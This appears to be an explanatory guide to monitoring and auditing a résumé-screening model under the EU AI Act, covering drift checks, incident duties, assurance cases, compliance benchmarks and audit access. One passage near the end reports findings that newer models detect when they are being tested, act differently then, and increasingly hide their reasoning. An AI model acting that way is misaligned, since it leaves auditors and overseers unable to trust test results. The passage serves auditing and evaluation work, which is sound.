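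Paul and Nandy's risk registry tracks changes in five things: the pattern of a model's outputs, the retrieved documents, the model's written instructions, the small add-ons that adapt it, and its capabilities. The mildest signals trigger an automatic robustness test within four hours. More serious ones also require a person to review the risks within 48 hours, and a new capability leads to a full reassessment.

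The company can measure accuracy in use by comparing the screener's scores with recruiters' decisions, but only decisions recorded before the recruiter sees a score are useful for this check. Recruiters who see the scores will tend to follow them, so agreement can rise while the model gets worse. Retraining requires the same care, because a model trained on decisions that followed its advice is partly learning from its own output.

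The company should also monitor group outcomes, both overall and for each employer, because opposite gaps can cancel out in the total. If one employer advances 40% of men and 20% of women, another does the reverse, and each has 100 applicants of each sex, the overall rate is 30% for both sexes. In a study by He and colleagues, staff at the job platform InfoJobs listed comparisons at several levels and thresholds that trigger alerts among the things they needed from a monitoring tool.

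Monitoring ethnicity raises an extra legal difficulty. According to He and colleagues, the Act's original exception for sensitive data covered only development, so consent under the GDPR was the realistic basis for monitoring after that stage. The exception that replaced it in 2026 is wider, but the company should get legal advice before relying on it for a system already in use.

### When a check fails in use

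A company can keep using its old model if the new one fails a check before release. If a model fails when it is already in use, applicants may already have lost interviews, and more will lose them while engineers look for the cause.

In ETSI's drift example, a model that predicts a retailer's sales reaches an index of 0.27, above the threshold of 0.20. The software changes the model's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain it within eight days. ETSI doesn't say whether the retailer should use the forecasts in the meantime. That may not matter much for stock levels, but eight more days of faulty rejections would be hard to defend.

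The résumé company should therefore decide in advance when to turn the scores off. Recruiters can read applications themselves for a week, which is slow but safe. In other settings, turning a model off can be dangerous. A hospital that disables a program for reading scans may delay urgent diagnoses, so it needs a backup in place before it starts using the program.

Going back to the previous version is often the quickest repair, but the company first has to check whether applicants have changed, because the older model may then do even worse. It also has to check whether that model's training data includes someone whose application the company has since erased, in which case the erasure gate would block the older model.

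Once the high-risk rules apply, the law also limits how long the company can wait to act. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform deployers. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the company may have to report unlawful discrimination by its screener. Missing an internal threshold doesn't automatically mean that the system is non-compliant or that a serious incident has occurred, so the company needs a lawyer to assess the result quickly.

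Fixing the model doesn't help the people it has already rejected. The company should use its logs to find everyone scored since the last successful check, and ask employers to reconsider the rejections. With 5,000 applications a week, a weekly check limits the number of people scored between checks to about 5,000, while a monthly check could leave more than 20,000.

| Part | Monitoring in the résumé screener |
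|---|---|
| Legal duty | The provider must monitor a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime (Article 72) and correct a system that doesn't comply (Article 20). |
| Interpretation | The screener should keep meeting its release pass marks on current applicants, for each large employer and overall. |
| Check | Every week, a script calculates the stability index, counts applicants in small groups, and repeats the tests of group outcomes by sex and of agreement with recruiters' first decisions. It combines several weeks where one has too few applicants. |
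| Pass mark | The index is at most 0.20, and all the release pass marks still hold. |
| Evidence | The weekly results, the model version, every alert, and the time and reasons for each decision that followed. |
| Response to failure | A high index triggers the full set of release tests within two days. If a test of outcomes fails, a named manager decides within one working day whether to turn off the scores, and a lawyer assesses who must be told. Employers review affected rejections. |

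The company should also rehearse this response. Twice a year, an engineer can feed the monitoring script a week of data altered to contain a known fault, and record how long it takes for the alert to reach the manager and for the scores to be switched off in a test copy of the product.

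## Judging whether the evidence shows compliance

An employer considering buying the résumé screener sees only what the company sends: test results, signed notes and a statement that the product complies. An auditor or regulator may start with the same documents. Each has to decide how much of this evidence to believe, and whether it would show compliance even if every figure were right.

### Who assesses the system

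The AI Act has two routes for the conformity assessment of a high-risk system. In self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider judges its own system. The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. The type of system determines the route, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act:

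| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, such as facial recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case it may assess itself |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires. If that law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards avoid outside assessment, they must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's high-risk requirements. |

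Harmonised standards don't yet cover the Act's main technical requirements. If the standards bodies don't produce the missing standards, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications. Unless standards or common specifications cover those requirements by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess compliance.

The résumé company will assess itself, with or without standards. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. No outsider has to read the file first, so the mark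 doesn't show an employer that the product was independently tested. The Commission can move hiring systems to outside assessment later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body also examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and then monitors the quality system. It can ask for the datasets and run its own tests. If no other check is sufficient, it can demand access to the trained model. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years. A provider that retrains its model every month could produce 48 versions in that time, so a buyer should ask which version the body examined.

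The provider usually chooses its own notified body, so it has an incentive to look for a lenient one. The Act counters this mainly by requiring notified bodies to tell each other when they refuse or withdraw an approval. The provider has no choice when a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, because a public supervisory authority then acts as the notified body.

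### Building an assurance case

Whoever does the assessment needs a way to get from a folder of results to a conclusion. An assurance case is a structured argument that breaks a large claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. Engineers have long used such arguments to show that nuclear plants and aircraft are safe. A short one for the screener might look like this:

```
CLAIM  Version 14 doesn't unlawfully disadvantage women who apply
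       to the company's German customers.

  1.  In the test, women advanced at nearly the same rate as men.
      Evidence: 208 of 800 women and 324 of 1,200 men advanced
      (ratio 0.96, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.12).

  2.  The people in the test resemble the people who will apply.
      Evidence: a comparison with customers' recent applications,
      by job and sex.

  3.  Customers use the version that the company tested.
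      Evidence: matching hashes of the weights and settings.

  4.  A gap within that interval isn't a "particular disadvantage"
      in EU law, or an employer could justify it.
      Evidence: a lawyer's signed opinion.

      >>> NO TEST SUPPORTS STEP 4 <<<
```

The lawyer could cite *Seymour-Smith*, where the ratio was 0.89 and the Court of Justice considered the gap relatively small. But the interval in step 1 goes down to 0.83, and the Court didn't set a general threshold. More testing could narrow the interval, but it couldn't show what ratio a court would accept.

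A reviewer can make this more explicit by estimating the chance that each step is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't be higher than the sum:

```
step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
  5%   +   5%   +   1%   +  20%   =  31% at most
```

A much larger test might reduce the first figure to 1%, which would still leave 27%. The 20% is a guess about a legal question, so nobody should quote the total as a measurement. Still, it suggests the reviewer should spend more time on the legal opinion than on making the ratio more precise.

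People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, which can affect their judgement. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reviewer should therefore look for ways the claim could be false even if every step is true. For example, two opposite effects on women could cancel out in the overall ratio.

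### Can a language model do the reviewing?

Reading compliance documents is slow. Estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) put an assessment at up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system. The paper introduces a benchmark to test whether language models could do some of this work.

Real technical documentation is mostly confidential, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The excerpts cover eight uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and each concerns one of five articles of the AI Act (9, 10, 12, 14 or 15). They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards some violation.

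Six people with legal training, some of them still students, then rated the excerpts. Three raters read each excerpt and scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the documents were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate but too low for strong conclusions. One rater was consistently harsh and another consistently generous, and leaving both out would have raised the figure to about 0.79. Raters disagreed most on Articles 10 and 15, which rely heavily on words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate". They scored one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5. Because trained readers can differ that much about a few paragraphs, a buyer shouldn't treat one reviewer's verdict as settled.

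The researchers gave ten language models the same task and compared their scores with the experts' median. These results for four of the models show agreement as a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Agreement with the experts | Average difference from their score |
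|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A reviewer who always answered 3 would be within one point of only 54% of the individual expert scores. The weaker models mostly erred towards leniency, which is a problem for an auditor whose job is to find faults. o3 mini scored 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, its bias shrank but its other results got worse.

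All ten models are now old, and current ones may do better. The benchmark's main limit is that it tests how well models read documents about systems that don't exist, and higher scores wouldn't change that. If a provider falsely writes that it tested for bias, the experts and the model will probably both believe it. Faults a language model invented on request may also be easier to spot than faults a company has tried to hide. And as with the earlier comparison between an automated framework and a manual audit, agreement between two reviewers doesn't show what both missed.

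*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for a narrower task. Unlike most online compliance checkers, the tool starts from detailed answers about a system's testing, logging and human oversight, and looks for 20 specific types of gap. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, such as a log retention period shorter than six months. A language model classifies the ambiguous cases, and the last step compares answers to different questions.

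They tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The tool found about 32 of these and reported about eight others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real gaps found with the share of reports that were right, was 0.831. GPT-4o, given descriptions of the gap types and a few examples, scored 0.533.

The gain from adding rules looks real, but the sample is small, and Driouich and colleagues didn't formally measure at scale how often the experts agreed. They also don't say whether the real questionnaires they had checked their gap types against were separate from the 41 test items.

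The tool also treats a question about fairness as compliant if a company marks it "N/A" and explains that its system doesn't use demographic data. This is doubtful, because the résumé company could truthfully write the same after deleting the "sex" field, and its screener might still penalise career breaks. Driouich and colleagues warn against treating the tool's output as certification and present it as support for expert reviewers, which seems the right use for it.

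### Reading the code as well

Code can contradict the documents. If the instructions state that a recruiter reviews every rejection, an auditor can look for the point in the program where a score becomes a rejection and check whether the program requires a recruiter's review first.

In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) traced what 173 open-source projects did with their models' output. They found 45 in which the output drove a decision or recommendation, and only nine of those had a step for human involvement. One driving project sent a model's output directly to the throttle and brakes.

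The researchers also checked the 45 projects against the terms of use of the models they relied on and found potential breaches in 25. The most common involved OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review.

These findings are weaker evidence about the AI Act than the paper suggests. Arshid and colleagues classified projects as high-risk by topic labels such as "healthcare", "drones" and "blockchain" rather than by intended purpose, and blockchain isn't on the Act's high-risk list. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which doesn't always mean a built-in approval step. Breaking a supplier's terms is a breach of contract but doesn't necessarily break the law. An auditor could still usefully apply the method to a single product after classifying that product properly.

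### When good results mislead

Accurate figures can still mislead. Suppose the company tests the screener on applications from ten employers and sends a buyer the results for the three where women did best. If the screener had only a 30% chance of passing with any one employer, it would still pass with at least three of the ten 62% of the time. The buyer can look for signs that the company had no reason for its choice before it saw the results. For example, the note that names the three employers may be dated after the first test, or the log of test runs may skip from 11 to 19. The buyer can ask for the missing runs, or name a fourth employer and ask for that result.

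A subtler problem is that reusing the same test can inflate scores without anyone intending it. Engineers might try 20 versions of the screener on the same 500 altered résumés and keep the best. If every version has a true pass rate of 90% and their errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. An auditor can detect this by testing the chosen version on new résumés from the same kinds of applicant and seeing whether its score falls. With 1,500 new résumés, the auditor would have roughly a 90% chance of showing that the true rate is below 92.5%. Test scores that rise every month while customers' complaints stay level are a warning sign that takes less work to check.

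The results may also come from a different product than the one in use. A hash of the weights doesn't cover everything that affects a score. The employer may have changed the settings, the company may have compressed the model to save memory, or a supplier may have updated a language model that the screener calls over the internet. To check, an auditor can submit 300 of the test résumés through the employer's account. A screener with no randomness should return exactly the scores in the report, so any difference needs an explanation. Even if all 300 match, up to about 1% of similar résumés could still get different scores.

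Finally, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, replayed a scenario in which a model had attacked a real software project. Newer models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. It is therefore hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

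The original screener only scores résumés, so it can't detect that it is being tested. A version built on a language model might detect a test when it reads the same résumé 50 times with different names. The clearest sign of this is that it behaves differently on obvious tests than on realistic ones, so an auditor should write test résumés that look like ordinary applications and compare the results with the employer's logs. If the model writes out its reasoning, any mention of a test is another sign. The absence of a mention proves little, because the institute also found that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

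### What auditors can see, and who pays them

A buyer needs access to the system and its records to check nearly all of these signs. A buyer who gets only a summary can't see gaps in the run log or submit new résumés.

| What the auditor gets | What they can find out | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the company's account is complete and consistent | Anything the company left out or got wrong |
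| Permission to submit résumés | How a score changes when one detail does, such as a career break | How real applicants fare |
| Logs, with applicants' sex | Women's and men's selection rates at each employer | Why the rates differ |
| Weights and training data | The cause of a gap, and whether another model would have a smaller one | How recruiters use the scores |

Even a company that cooperates fully cannot give the auditor its ethnicity data, because Article 4a prohibits it. The auditor can still supply the test script and watch the company run it.

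An auditor with good access may still hesitate to report bad news about a paying client. A second review helps. New York's Comptroller, for example, found potential violations that the city had missed.

The largest AI companies will soon face the same question. In September 2026, six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

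The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. They could usefully spend January learning how the companies' systems work. But a company might also ask its new auditor to help write the standards, in which case the auditor would later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about that conflict and notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, leave out the major risks and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the auditors' work. The argument holds even though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such rules.

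An employer buying the screener can get some of this protection by contract. The auditor's fee shouldn't depend on the result, the report should list what the auditor didn't examine, and the company shouldn't be able to withhold the report because it dislikes the findings.

### Checking a model without seeing its secrets

Companies have a reason to resist the deeper kinds of access, since a competitor could copy the screener from its weights. *Closing the Verification Gap in the EU AI Act*, a short post on a European Commission discussion site, proposes to resolve this with software that inspects a system's outputs before users see them, applies legal requirements as automatic rules, watches for patterns over time, and keeps a log that nobody can alter. The software would alert the authority to any violation it detects without disclosing the underlying data.

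The post is right that companies mostly demonstrate compliance through their own reports, but it understates regulators' powers. Under Article 74, authorities can examine a high-risk system's documentation and datasets, and its source code as a last resort. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council also allows the Commission's AI Office to conduct on-site inspections for the systems it supervises.

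The proposal includes no test results, and someone would still have to decide what counts as a violation of an open standard before the software could send an alert. If the company makes that decision and the authority never sees the data, a badly chosen rule could fail to trigger alerts for years.

A narrower version seems more promising for the screener:

1. The company gives the auditor a hash of the model and its settings, which fixes the version without revealing it.
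2. Only then does the auditor choose the test résumés, and keeps them secret.
3. A computer that neither side can tamper with runs the model on the résumés. It confirms the hash and releases only each group's totals.
4. The auditor later submits some of the same résumés through a customer's account and checks that the scores lead to the same totals.

The company can't tune its model to a test it has never seen, and the auditor never handles the weights. A stronger cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a secret model produced a particular result without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which may be acceptable for a small screener but is hard for a large language model.

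Both methods can show that a calculation was done correctly, but not that it was the right one to do. If the auditor's résumés don't resemble those of real applicants, the totals will be accurate but won't show how real applicants are treated. Secrecy also hides the causes of a disparity. The auditor might learn that women advance at 0.75 times the men's rate but not that a penalty for career breaks is responsible. The employer's lawyer can't judge whether a practice is justified without knowing what it is.
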